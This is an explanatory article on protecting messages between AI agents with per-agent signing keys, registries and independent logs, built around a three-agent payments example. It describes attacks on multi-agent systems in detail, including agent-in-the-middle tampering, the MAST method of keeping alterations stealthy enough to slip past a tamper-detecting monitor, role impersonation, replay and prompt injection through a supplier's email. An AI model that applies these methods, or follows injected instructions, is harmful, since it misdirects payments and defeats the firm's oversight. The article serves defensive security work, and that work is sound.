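# Signing and independently logging the messages between AI agents

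## How AI agents exchange instructions and who can interfere

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mail client, a database or a bank's payment interface. Many systems run several agents that send one another messages containing instructions, results and approvals. Signing and independent logging help protect those messages. With signing, each agent attaches to every message a value that only the holder of its secret key can compute, and the receiver checks the value before acting. With independent logging, a separate service records what each agent received and did, and the agents cannot alter the record or turn off the logging.

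Signing and independent logging both exist because a message can make an agent act. If an agent with access to a bank account moves money when it receives the right message, anyone who can produce that message has, in effect, access to the account.

The example used throughout is a firm whose accounts department runs three agents. The email reader has read-only access to the mailbox and reports what it finds in incoming mail. It cannot send money. The planner is the orchestrating agent, which breaks a goal into parts and hands them to other agents. It decides what to do based on the reader's report. The payments agent holds the credentials for the firm's bank account. Normally, when a supplier's invoice arrives, the reader reports it and the planner sends the payments agent one line, "pay invoice 4417, $1,800, to account X". The payments agent then pays, although nothing in that line shows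 who wrote it.

### How the order travels

If all three agents run inside one program, the planner can call the payments agent as a function and wait for the answer. According to Mastra's *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*, a page by a vendor of agent software, a call inside the program can fail with an error, while a network call adds the risk of dropped connections, missed events and forged descriptions of agents. A function call gives an outsider little opportunity to get between the two agents, but whoever controls the process they share controls all three.

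Frameworks for building AI agents differ in how tightly they constrain the messages agents exchange. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) compares two of them. In AutoGen, agents converse in structured exchanges of ordinary prose, so a compromised agent can persuade the others to make an error. In LangGraph, messages follow routes the developer sets in advance, which makes them easier to audit. But an attacker can still hide an instruction in a message's metadata, where a filter that scans only the main content will miss it.

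A message queue stores each message until the receiver collects it, so the planner can send its order while the payments agent is busy or offline. Until the order is collected, it sits on a machine that may belong to neither agent, and anyone with write access to the queue can change it. Agents can also communicate without addressing each other, through shared memory, which is a file or database that one agent writes to and others read later. A note that the supplier's account is now Y may stay there for weeks and affect every payment made in that time.

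Agents on different machines, or from different firms, need a common network protocol, such as Agent2Agent (A2A). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, and version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In A2A, the planner would send its order as an ordinary web request. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists the fields of a message: an identifier, the content in one or more parts, a role, and some optional references and metadata. The role field shows whether the requesting or the answering side sent the message, but does not name the agent. The message has no signature field, though developers could add one through the protocol's extension mechanism if both ends agreed on it.

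In A2A, a client agent puts its credentials in the header of the web request, not in the message (Red Hat, 2025). Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, part of the project's own documentation, explains that A2A treats agents as standard web applications so that firms can keep using their existing security tools. The specification requires encryption in production and requires the server to authenticate every request. Signatures appear only on agent cards, where agents publish their skills and network addresses, and they are optional. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, adds that a signature protects the card's integrity but does not establish whether the organisation behind the key is trustworthy.

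This design is sensible for two programs with a single connection between them, but weaker when an intermediary sits between them. The credential is attached to the request, so once a server has accepted the request and passed the order along, nothing attached to the order shows where it came from.

### Five ways to lose $1,800

Suppose the order goes through a queue, and an attacker who can write to the queue replaces account X with account Y. A payments agent that checks only the invoice number and amount against the books finds nothing wrong, because both are still correct. *MIRROR* (2026), a paper on message integrity between agents, calls attacks that manipulate messages in transit "Agent-in-the-Middle" and describes the communication layer of multi-agent systems as largely unprotected.

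The email reader could also fall under an attacker's control, write its own order and label it as coming from the planner. The reader has no permission to pay anybody, but if the payments agent relies on the label, the attacker still gets the payment. This is privilege escalation, which means obtaining an action that one's own permissions do not allow. No permissions have changed, because the attacker used those of the payments agent. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, call this role impersonation and note that frameworks encourage it by assigning roles such as "Manager" and "Worker". The attacker may not need to start a conversation, because some message formats carry an identifier that ties related messages together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes attackers who insert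 a message under an existing identifier so that it looks like the next turn of a legitimate exchange.

An attacker can also replay a genuine message, which means sending it again unchanged so that the receiver acts on it a second time. Suppose the planner issues its order on Monday and the payments agent pays. If somebody sends the same order again on Thursday, byte for byte, the supplier receives another $1,800. The supplier is the obvious suspect here. Checking the content does not help, because the content is correct. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on one family of agents, describes replays of old authorisation messages and tokens, which could do more harm because one approval may allow more than one payment. Messages can also be repeated without an attacker. An A2A server must try at least once to deliver each status notification and may send it again, so the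 specification advises clients to process notifications so that a duplicate has no further effect.

In the next case every message is authentic. The supplier's email contains a line telling the model that the bank details have changed and to use account Y for this invoice. The reader includes the line in its report, the planner acts on it, and the payments agent receives a correctly signed order to pay account Y. This is called prompt injection: someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. OWASP (2025), a security project that publishes a list of ten main risks for agents, cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants silently leak data to attackers. The list rightly has a separate entry for insecure communication between agents, because even a perfectly secure channel would deliver the injected order.

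Finally, after the money has gone to account Y by one of these routes, someone could edit the log so that the order appears to have named Y from the start. The firm could then no longer tell whether the planner, the queue or the payments agent was at fault. An A2A task history may not settle this, because the specification lets the agent handling the task decide which messages the history keeps. The problem is worse when the agents belong to different organisations. Ko and colleagues point out that each organisation keeps its own logs, so nobody has a single trace from the first message to the final action.

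### Where the attacker stands

Which of these an attacker can manage depends mainly on position.

An outsider on the channel controls part of the path, which may be a network link, the queue, or a proxy that receives and forwards traffic. This man-in-the-middle can read, alter, withhold or insert messages, and so could change the account number or replay an old order. The outsider has none of the agents' keys, but withholding a message doesn't require one, and signatures can't prevent it.

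A compromised agent has valid credentials, and the other agents expect messages from it. An intruder who takes over its machine and copies its key can sign messages from anywhere until someone revokes the key. Alternatively, an intruder may only steer the model with injected text, in which case the key stays in place and the agent's own software signs messages on the attacker's behalf. Steering takes far less effort, because it can require no more than an email to an address on the firm's website, and the sender needs no prior access to the channel or the system.

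The operator is the person or firm that runs the agents and has administrator rights over the machines, the queue and the log. A dishonest employee or an intruder with an administrator's password may have the same access. Operators can do everything the other attackers can. They are also the natural suspects when a log is changed later, since a well-built system gives the agents no write access to it. The operator can also use the agents' signing keys unless they are kept in hardware that even an administrator cannot open, which limits the use of an agent's signature as evidence against its own operator.

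Research has not covered these positions evenly, and steering an agent is much better understood than tampering with the channel between agents. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds concerned the model's inputs, especially prompt injection, and work on attacks outnumbered work on defences by 3.9 to 1. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, found that none of the earlier studies it reviewed had analysed an individual agent protocol at the level of its specification.

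### The joint guidance of May 2026

Governments have also addressed the channel between agents. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with five cyber security agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance: CISA and NSA in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote it for government, critical infrastructure and industry.

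In a brief passage on communication, the agencies say that agents may use insecure protocols or authentication methods, and that attackers who listen in can learn how the system works. Attackers could also "alter, replay, or spoof messages between agentic components", and so inject commands into the receiving component. These attacks correspond to the changed account number, the repeated order and the forged order. The agencies cover the other two failures elsewhere. They warn that a phishing email could carry a prompt that convinces an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and that attackers could use a compromised agent to alter logs.

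In a hypothetical scenario from the six agencies' guidance, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, which the agencies call a "confused deputy" problem. The audit log looks normal because every action ran under a trusted identity. The scenario is good evidence that the agencies consider such attacks worth guarding against, but the guidance includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how often they happen.

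Their recommendations outline both defences. They want developers to separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", which matches the division between planner, email reader and payments agent. They want authorised commands to be cryptographically signed, messages to be checked for integrity and freshness before use, and agents to have no write access to logs. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that can empty a bank account, even if it signs its messages.

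### The cryptographic tools

Five tools come up again and again. They differ in what they show, and in who can check it.

| Tool | Who holds the secret | What it shows | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Nobody; there is no secret | Two copies are identical | Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the hash |
| Message authentication code (MAC) | Sender and receiver | The message comes unaltered from someone who holds the shared key | Only holders of that key |
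| Signature | The signer alone | The message comes unaltered from the holder of the signing key | Anyone with the public key |
| Certificate | The issuing authority | The authority vouches that a public key belongs to a named party | Anyone who trusts the authority |
| Mutual TLS | Each end holds its own key | Who is at the other end of this connection | The two ends, while they are connected |

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. Changing a single character of the order produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so the attacker who rewrites the order in the queue can attach a new hash to match. A hash therefore helps only if it reaches the payments agent by a route the attacker does not control.

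A MAC closes that gap with a shared secret. The planner computes a tag t = MAC(k, m) from the key k and the message m, and sends both m and t. The payments agent recomputes the tag with its own copy of k and compares the two, as described in IEEE's *Message authentication*. An attacker without k cannot produce a valid tag for an altered order, but every holder of k can. If all three agents share a single key, the email reader can forge the planner's tag. If only the planner and the payments agent share it, the email reader cannot, but an auditor still cannot tell which of the two composed a disputed order. For this reason NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits MACs with authenticity and integrity but not with non-repudiation, meaning proof that the sender cannot later deny. Giving each pair of agents its own key also requires many keys, from three for three agents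 to 190 for twenty.

Digital signatures use two keys. The planner computes s = Sign(sk, m) with its signing key sk, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key pk can run Verify(pk, m, s), which returns true only if s matches exactly that message and that key. The payments agent can therefore check the order but cannot forge one, and an auditor can repeat the check a year later. The definitions in NIST's *digital signature* entry include authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation, but not confidentiality. Anyone who intercepts a signed order can still read it.

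This assumes that the payments agent has the planner's real public key and not an attacker's substitute. To address this risk, a certification authority checks who owns a key and issues a certificate, a signed document containing the owner's identity and public key, as MITRE's *Message Authentication* explains. Both sides must trust the same authority, or authorities that recognise each other. That is easy to arrange within one firm but may not be between firms. Ko and colleagues warn that agents without a shared trust anchor cannot readily verify each other, which exposes them to impersonation and man-in-the-middle attacks.

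TLS is the encryption behind web addresses that begin with https. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both ends do. Each end therefore knows the other's verified identity before the first A2A message is sent, according to *Integrate with A2A*, a page in the documentation for certified, a mutual TLS tool. A2A offers mutual TLS as one of five ways to authenticate, alongside API keys and various kinds of login.

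Mutual TLS protects a single connection, but an order may outlast its connection or cross several. If a queue or proxy sits between the planner and the payments agent, the connection on each side is encrypted, but the order is readable at the queue or proxy. *MIRROR* makes this point about any intermediary that terminates TLS. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for company systems, therefore prescribes a signature on every A2A message as well as mutual TLS. It also notes that encrypting the channel does not prevent replay. TLS rejects a repeated packet within one connection, but not an old order that arrives over a new one.

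Mutual TLS between agents does not provide non-repudiation, although the joint guidance recommends it "to ensure non-repudiation". By NIST's definition, non-repudiation lets a third party determine whether a given entity signed a message. In mutual TLS, the two ends prove their identities when they connect, but then protect the traffic with keys that both of them hold, as with a MAC. The payments agent could therefore have invented any line in a recording of the session. Signing commands, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separately, provides the missing proof. But as *MIRROR* explains, someone then has to issue, store and regularly replace private keys inside the agent software.

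## Altering messages in transit and how often it works

A man-in-the-middle between the planner and the payments agent can pass on the planner's messages unchanged, alter them, delay them, block them or invent new ones. Two research groups have measured how altered messages affect systems of language-model agents, and in most of their tests the attacker got the result they wanted without tampering with the agents themselves.

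### What the attacker can and cannot touch

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, set the tighter limits on the attacker, who can intercept and replace only the messages going to one agent. The attacker cannot access the agents' models, role prompts, tools or databases, or the messages between other agents. The attacker knows what task the system is working on, but not which models it uses or how the agents are connected. In the accounts department, such an attacker could rewrite every message to the planner but could not open the mailbox or use the bank credentials.

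Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, assume a more capable attacker, who controls some of the links between agents and watches the system long enough to spread changes over many rounds of conversation. The attacker still cannot directly edit an agent's memory or role description, but an altered message enters the recipient's context like any other message.

### Replacing one agent's messages

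In the Agent-in-the-Middle (AiTM) attack by He and colleagues, a separate language model read each message intercepted on its way to the victim, judged how far the conversation had moved towards the attacker's goal, and wrote a new instruction for the victim. The researchers built the target systems in AutoGen and in Camel, another framework for agents that converse in assigned roles. The agents and the attacker all used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI.

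The agents answered multiple-choice biology and physics questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and solved short programming problems from two collections, HumanEval and MBPP. In some runs the attacker wanted a particular wrong output. For questions, this was the letter four places after the right one, which always falls outside the four options. For programming problems, it was a program with an extra function that lists the files in the users' directory. In other runs the attacker wanted the system to refuse the task. The success rate is the share of tasks in which the final output matched the attacker's goal.

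The extra function appeared in 73.1% to 98.5% of the programming tasks, depending on the framework and how the agents were connected. Attempts to cause a refusal succeeded in 63.8% to 99.3% of tasks, and attempts to change the answer succeeded in 40.7% to 93.1%. He and colleagues suggest that the other agents accept the extra function more easily because it does not interfere with the solution, whereas a changed answer is noticeable. A false account number is probably more like the extra function than a changed answer, because it is well formed and leaves the invoice and the amount correct.

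These figures depend on the attacker being persuasive. In an AutoGen group where every agent could talk to every other, the attack's success rate for biology answers fell from 43.9% to 13.6% when the inserted text was less persuasive.

The paper also reports attacks on MetaGPT and ChatDev, two existing systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT the attack succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of tasks. In ChatDev it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% when the victim was the chief technology officer or the programmer, and never when it was the chief executive or the chief product officer. The paper's claim of more than 40% "in all cases" is therefore wrong. ChatDev fixes the goal and output of each phase, and in the opening phase the agents may only discuss what kind of product to build, so an attacker who reached only those conversations had no way to get code into the program.

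### Small changes over several rounds

In AiTM, the attacker argues openly with its victim, which makes the attack easy to notice. Yan and colleagues designed their attack, MAST (for "multi-round adaptive stealthy tampering"), to keep each altered message close to the original in meaning and wording. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose a recipient and an intermediate goal in each round, or to leave the messages unaltered. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, powered both the target agents and a "tamper defender", which checked whether each message suited its sender and the task and whether it contained anything malicious.

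Across six kinds of task and three arrangements of agents, the attacker's goal appeared in the final output in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases. Yan and colleagues also told a language model to look for tampering and computed a stealth score from its verdicts, where a higher score means fewer alarms. MAST scored between 67.5 and 82.6, while AiTM, a cruder attack run against the same systems, scored between 12.1 and 48.5.

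The success rates of the two attacks are not directly comparable, because a MAST attacker sets a goal for each task and can choose an easy one, while an AiTM attacker has to reach a fixed goal. MAST also depends heavily on training, without which its average success was between 31.9% and 36.3%. But the training took only about four and a half hours on four graphics processors, so it would not delay a determined attacker for long.

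Using better models in the target system made the attack somewhat less successful. With GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agents, MAST succeeded in 63.1% to 86.3% of cases. On knowledge questions in a chain of GPT-4o agents, the rate fell from 81.6% to 63.7%, which is more than the marginal drop the paper describes. Agents built on the models of late 2026 may resist better still, but attackers can also use newer models, and He and colleagues found that a stronger model on the attacker's side raised the success rate.

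### Arrangement, position and number of messages

Both groups varied how the agents were connected. In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the one before it. In a fully connected network, every agent receives messages from all the others. In a tree or hierarchy, lower agents report to a parent. The figures below are success rates, in per cent, for causing wrong answers to the MMLU physics questions. The first column is for AutoGen with GPT-4o, and the other two are for Llama-3.1-70B.

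| Arrangement | AiTM, run by He and colleagues | AiTM, run by Yan and colleagues | MAST, run by Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 87.6 | 74.8 | 82.4 |
| Fully connected | 50.9 | 64.2 | 80.8 |
| Tree or hierarchy | 45.4 | 52.9 | 85.6 |

AiTM worked best in chains in both laboratories, probably because everyone downstream of the victim depends on what the victim passes on, while in a fully connected group the other agents can object. But MAST worked best in hierarchies on five of the six tasks, so the AiTM results don't show that a hierarchy is safe.

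The likely explanation is that MAST can choose its target, which greatly affects success. When He and colleagues moved the AiTM attack on AutoGen from a lower agent in the tree to its parent, success on biology questions rose from 40.7% to 67.4%. In the fully connected group, moving it from the second speaker to the third raised success from 43.9% to 95.3%. The corresponding Camel figures are less reliable because the paper's two tables swap them between the tree and the fully connected group. For the accounts department, these results suggest that the last message before the payment needs the most protection.

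Neither group varied only the number of messages intercepted, so these studies don't show how success grows with each further message. The nearest thing to evidence is a worked example from Yan and colleagues, in which three agents discuss a physics question about capacitors and all start with the right answer. The attacker alters one message in the first round, one in the second and none in the third. Each alteration changes the combined capacitance of two capacitors from half of one capacitor's value to twice one capacitor's value. By the fourth round, two of the three agents give the attacker's answer. The paper calls this a consensus, although the third agent still gives the right answer.

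Those agents had several rounds to recover, and one of them did correct itself for a while. The payments agent receives one order and pays without a chance to recover, so one altered message is enough to cause a wrong payment.

### Why altered text works on a language model

An ordinary payments program takes an invoice number, an amount and an account number, each in a set format. It rejects the order if the amount is missing or the account number has too few digits. It would still accept account Y in place of account X, because Y is also a valid account number. Checking the format therefore limits an attacker to changing the values in those three fields, but doesn't stop them from entering false values in the correct format.

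An attacker has many more options when a payments agent takes its orders as prose. The attacker can add a reason for urgency, an exception to a rule or a claim of authority, and the model may act on any of these. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) attributes this weakness to models treating every message as part of their context without checking whether it is reliable. The zeros for ChatDev fit this explanation, because its designers had narrowed what the agents could usefully say to each other.

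The same paper tests a filter meant to make up for this lack of scepticism. The filter uses a model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly it draws on each part of its input. These weights follow different patterns for trustworthy and untrustworthy messages. Against agents running on Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal version of AiTM succeeded in 73.5% to 94.6% of cases without the filter and 14.1% to 24.8% with it. In undisturbed runs that reached the right answer, the filter still flagged 6.7% to 9.6% of messages. The paper's lead author also led the AiTM study, so the high success rates without the filter are not an independent replication, though the rerun by Yan and colleagues comes closer to one.

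A filter of this kind looks for problems in the text, and it misses some bad messages and flags some good ones. An altered order fails a signature check however natural the new wording looks.

### Who can reach the channel

All of these success rates assume that the attacker can already intercept messages, and the experiments don't measure how often that happens. He and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing to decentralised systems, whose agents run on different servers and communicate over networks open to eavesdropping. But Yan and colleagues note that AutoGen and MetaGPT mostly run as native code, in which agents communicate through function calls or between processes. When all the agents share one process, an outsider has no channel to intercept, and anyone who can alter the function calls could also rewrite the agents' prompts, which the AiTM rules forbid.

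The assumption is more realistic when the agents run on separate machines. Properly configured TLS keeps outsiders off the network links, but an intruder in a queue or proxy can still alter the order, and so can a dishonest firm that relays messages for others.

Researchers have found a more basic weakness in servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. An MCP server can run on the user's machine, inside the same trust boundary as the agent that calls it. It can also run remotely as a web service, and then it needs the same protections as any other web service.

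Many remote MCP servers don't require authentication. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two security search engines and confirmed 7,973 live servers by opening an MCP session with each. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 29% relied on fixed tokens or keys, and the rest used OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant a program limited access to an account. A manual check of 100 confirmed servers found one false positive, which suggests the count is accurate.

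The risk from the open servers is less clear. Most of the servers Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a firm's internal customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records with names, telephone numbers and addresses.

In a second scan, *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers in July 2026, tested 414 of them and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. That figure is less alarming than it looks, because a server without OAuth may still require a key. In the count by Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers had no OAuth, but well over a third of those used a token or key instead. Padilla's work is a single-author preprint with a much smaller sample. Its most useful finding may be how quickly servers come and go. Of 464 servers confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so the results of any such scan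 can quickly go out of date.

Neither scan measured interception. Zhou and colleagues assume that TLS holds, and Padilla excludes man-in-the-middle attacks. Both scans cover tool servers, not servers that use A2A. They show that many operators don't check who is calling. If the payments agent ran on a server like that, an attacker could send it an order directly, without intercepting messages from the planner.

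OWASP lists this kind of failure as ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". Its December 2025 announcement sums up the entry as "Spoofed inter-agent messages misdirected entire clusters". OWASP insists that the risks on the list are not theoretical, but the announcement names no incident for ASI07, although it does for some neighbouring entries, such as an attack on Gemini's memory for ASI06. The entry shows that security specialists take the risk seriously, but it is weak evidence that attackers have exploited it widely.

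### What a signature would have caught

Both attacks, as the researchers ran them, would have failed if the agents had signed their messages and rejected any message without a valid signature. Each attack delivers text that the supposed sender never wrote, and the attacker holds no agent's key to sign it with. Keeping its changes small would not help MAST, because any change to a signed message makes the signature invalid. The agents would also have to reject unsigned messages, since otherwise an attacker could replace the text and remove the signature.

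Neither Yan et al. nor He et al. tested this defence. Yan et al. recommend signed messages, among other measures. He et al. discuss strict limits on format and content, and a monitor that reads every message. They don't discuss signatures, which is odd because their attack depends on the victim being unable to tell who wrote a message.

Signatures would also expose an order that an outsider invents and sends to an open server. They would not expose an order that the planner signed after a supplier's email misled it. They would also miss a replayed order, unless the signed text includes something that lets the receiver recognize that the order was already used.

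Signing also does not guarantee that a message arrives. When the payments agent rejects an altered order, the order is lost, and the supplier goes unpaid until someone resends it. An attacker who only wants to stop the work can therefore still do so by corrupting one character of each message or by deleting the messages. The refusal attacks in the AiTM study reached their high success rates by persuading agents to give up, but an attacker in the same position could stop the work without persuading them.

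Deleting a message can also cause a payment. Suppose the planner orders payment of invoice 4417 for Friday, then learns that the invoice is in dispute and sends a signed cancellation. The attacker deletes the cancellation or delays it until Saturday. The order still carries a valid signature, and unless the messages have serial numbers or the order needs a fresh confirmation, the payments agent can't tell that anything is missing and pays the invoice on Friday.

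## A separate signing key for each agent

A valid signature shows that an order came from someone who could use a particular signing key. It identifies the planner only if no other agent can use that key. If several agents can use it, the payments agent can tell only that one of them wrote the order.

### How the reader could forge the planner

Suppose the firm gives all three agents the same secret key k, and every message carries a MAC computed with it. An intruder takes over the email reader's machine and finds k. The intruder writes an order m, "From the planner: pay invoice 4417, $1,800, to account Y", computes the tag MAC(k, m) and puts both in the queue. The payments agent computes MAC(k, m) with its own copy of k, gets the same tag and pays.

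The log now contains an order labelled "planner" with a valid tag. Any of the three agents could have produced the tag, including the payments agent, so the log doesn't show which machine to shut down. The firm has to replace k on all three machines, and it has reason to doubt every message the agents have sent since the theft.

With separate key pairs, the same intruder has only the reader's signing key, sk_R. Because the order has the planner's name on it, the payments agent checks it against the planner's public key, pk_P. Verify(pk_P, m, Sign(sk_R, m)) returns false, and the payments agent rejects the order. If the intruder put the reader's name on the order instead, the signature would be valid, but the reader's role does not include ordering payments. In both cases the signature matches the reader's public key, so the firm knows which machine to inspect.

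*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposal to extend a common login standard to agents, advises against shared secrets because automated systems are more likely to leak them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. They warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations protect poorly, share among agents or never change.

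AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* is less strict. It also warns against one key for all agents, but recommends a key pair for each "trust zone", a group of agents with a similar level of trust, so that a stolen key endangers only one zone. But it also says signing proves that "a specific agent" sent a message, and a zone key can prove that only if a single agent in the zone may sign with it. If the reader and the planner shared a zone, the reader's forged order would pass the check.

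### From creation to revocation

The firm first generates the planner's key pair, ideally inside the service that will do the signing, so that the secret key never leaves it. An administrator then links the public key to the planner, usually in a registry that lists agents with their public keys and roles. Before adding an entry, the administrator sends the planner's signing service a random number, which the service signs with the new secret key and returns. This shows that the applicant holds the secret key and isn't registering somebody else's public key. The entry might be "key P-7, planner, may order supplier payments, valid from 1 October to 31 December".

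The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping a trusted registry that ties identities to authorised roles, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. They also recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running. This can reveal a retired agent whose key still works, or a running agent that nobody registered.

The registry then becomes a target, because anyone who can edit it can enter their own key as the planner's, and messages signed with that key will pass every later check. It needs at least as much protection as the bank credentials, and no agent should be able to write to it. Ghumare notes that A2A has no standard registry, so firms that use it have to supply their own. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) adds that A2A has no step for admitting or removing an agent, and that an agent "exists"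 once it has published its card.

The planner's software attaches the signature and the key's identifier to each order, and the payments agent looks up that identifier in the registry. When the key is due for rotation, the firm registers a new key, P-8, while P-7 is still valid. The planner starts signing with P-8, and the firm retires P-7 once the last order signed with it has left the queue. The signing service then destroys the secret half of P-7, but the registry keeps the public half so that auditors can still check old orders.

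Rotating keys limits the harm from a theft that nobody notices. If the firm changes keys every three months, a stolen copy works for three months at most. But an intruder who still has access to the firm's key storage will take the next key too.

Revoking a key before it expires works only once the receivers know about it. If the payments agent refreshes its copy of the registry every hour, a thief may be able to keep using the key for up to an hour after it is revoked. Checking the live registry before every payment removes this delay but stops payments whenever the registry is offline, though for most firms a late payment costs less than a stolen one.

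Signatures made before the revocation are a harder problem. Suppose a thief copied P-7 on 10 November and the firm discovered this on the 14th. The thief can sign an order dated 3 November that looks exactly like a genuine one from that day. The firm can't tell the two apart by the signature alone, but it can use a log entry if somebody other than the agents keeps the log. If an order was logged on 3 November, the thief cannot have written it, because he didn't have the key until a week later. For an order with no such entry, the firm has to check the invoice and ask the supplier.

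Often the firm won't know the date of the theft and will have to assume the earliest plausible one. The firm should also refuse every P-7 order it has not yet carried out, whatever the order's date, and have the planner reissue it under P-8. The A2A specification forbids clients from using expired or revoked keys to verify agent cards, which makes sense for a card a client fetches today. An auditor reviewing last year's payments should instead check whether the key was valid when the log received the order.

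### Who vouches for a key

A registry works well for three agents in one department. With hundreds of agents, or with agents from other firms, a receiver needs a way to trust a key it has never seen. For this, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists tokens signed by an identity provider, certificates from a company's own authority, and decentralised identifiers for organisations that share no authority.

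A certificate from a central authority typically lasts for months, and receivers have to keep checking whether the authority has withdrawn it. Anyone who takes over the authority can also issue a certificate in the planner's name.

SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, makes that period much shorter. Its companion software, SPIRE, examines a program as it runs, checking, for instance, which machine it is on and which software image started it. If these match an entry for the planner, SPIRE issues a certificate or token that may last only an hour and replaces it automatically before it expires. A stolen copy soon becomes useless, so revocation matters less. But an auditor checking an order a year later needs the public key that was valid during that particular hour, so the log has to keep the certificate with the order.

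A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates without asking an authority. The name points to a document listing the holder's current public keys, so the holder can change keys and keep the name. If a supplier's agent has a DID, the firm can confirm that it is dealing with the same agent as last month. But anyone can create a DID, so someone the firm already trusts still has to vouch that the agent belongs to the supplier.

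| Scheme | Who vouches for the key | Usual lifetime | What happens after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central certificate | A certification authority | Months | The authority revokes the certificate, and receivers must check for this |
| SPIFFE identity | The firm's own issuing service | Minutes to hours | The stolen identity expires, unless the thief can obtain a new one |
| Decentralised identifier | The holder, plus anyone who signs a credential for it | Until the holder changes the key | The holder publishes a new key, if the thief has not done so first |

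The choice depends mostly on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems under one organisation, systems whose members accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The accounts department has one owner, so SPIFFE or internal certificates would be enough. A group of firms can agree on whose certificates to accept. On the open internet nobody can impose such an agreement, and the report lists agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

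### Keeping the key away from the model

A language model can repeat anything in its context, and an agent's tools can read any file they have access to. If the planner's signing key is in its prompt or in a configuration file, an injected instruction can get the planner to email the key to an attacker.

The key should therefore be kept in a separate signing service, which the planner's software can call but whose memory it cannot read. The software submits a finished order and gets back a signature. The service should have no operation that returns the key. AWS recommends this arrangement with its own key management service, where the sender calls one function to sign and the receiver calls another to verify.

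The planner still needs a credential to call the service, and an intruder could steal it. But the service can record each request made with that credential and cut off the caller. Someone who steals the signing key itself can sign offline for as long as receivers accept the key, leaving no trace until the orders arrive. The credential should also be short-lived, and SPIFFE can supply one without storing a password in a file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

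Ordinary code, not the model, should fill in the sender's name and choose the key. Otherwise an injected instruction could make the reader's model write "planner" in the sender field, and a signing service that doesn't check the sender might sign the message.

### When a hijacked agent asks for a signature

Even with all of this in place, an attacker can get an order signed without access to the planner's key. Suppose the attacker uses a supplier's email to persuade the planner to pay account Y. The planner's software sends the order to the signing service, which recognises the planner, signs the order and returns it.

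More frequent authentication would not help against a hijacked planner. The joint guidance recommends that agents supply fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call, but a planner can still supply that proof after it has been hijacked. The signing service therefore has to check the content of what it signs.

The simplest limit is to sign only the types of message that an agent's role requires. The service uses the reader's key only for reports about email, so an attacker who hijacks the reader can send a false report but cannot get a payment order signed. The planner does need to send payment orders, but the service can restrict their contents. For example, it might sign orders only for accounts on the firm's list of suppliers, up to $5,000 per order and $20,000 a day. It would then refuse the order for $1,800 to account Y because Y isn't on the list, even though the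 amount is within both limits.

The list of accounts provides most of the protection here. Without it, the attacker could get eleven orders of $1,800 signed in a day, $19,800 in all, before reaching the daily limit. The list helps only if the planner cannot edit it, since an injected instruction could otherwise make the planner add account Y before requesting the payment. The payments agent could apply the same rules, but putting them in the signing service is more useful when several receivers accept the planner's orders, because one limit then covers them all.

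AWS also recommends alarms for unusual signing activity, such as signing requests from an agent that should only verify messages, or a jump in volume that suggests a runaway loop. Many forged orders at once might set off such an alarm, but a single false payment probably wouldn't. AWS gives no figures for how often the alarms detect a problem.

These limits cap the loss and end the attacker's access when the hijack ends. They cannot stop an order that follows every rule but is still wrong, such as a payment to a listed supplier for goods that never arrived.

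### Checking the agent's code

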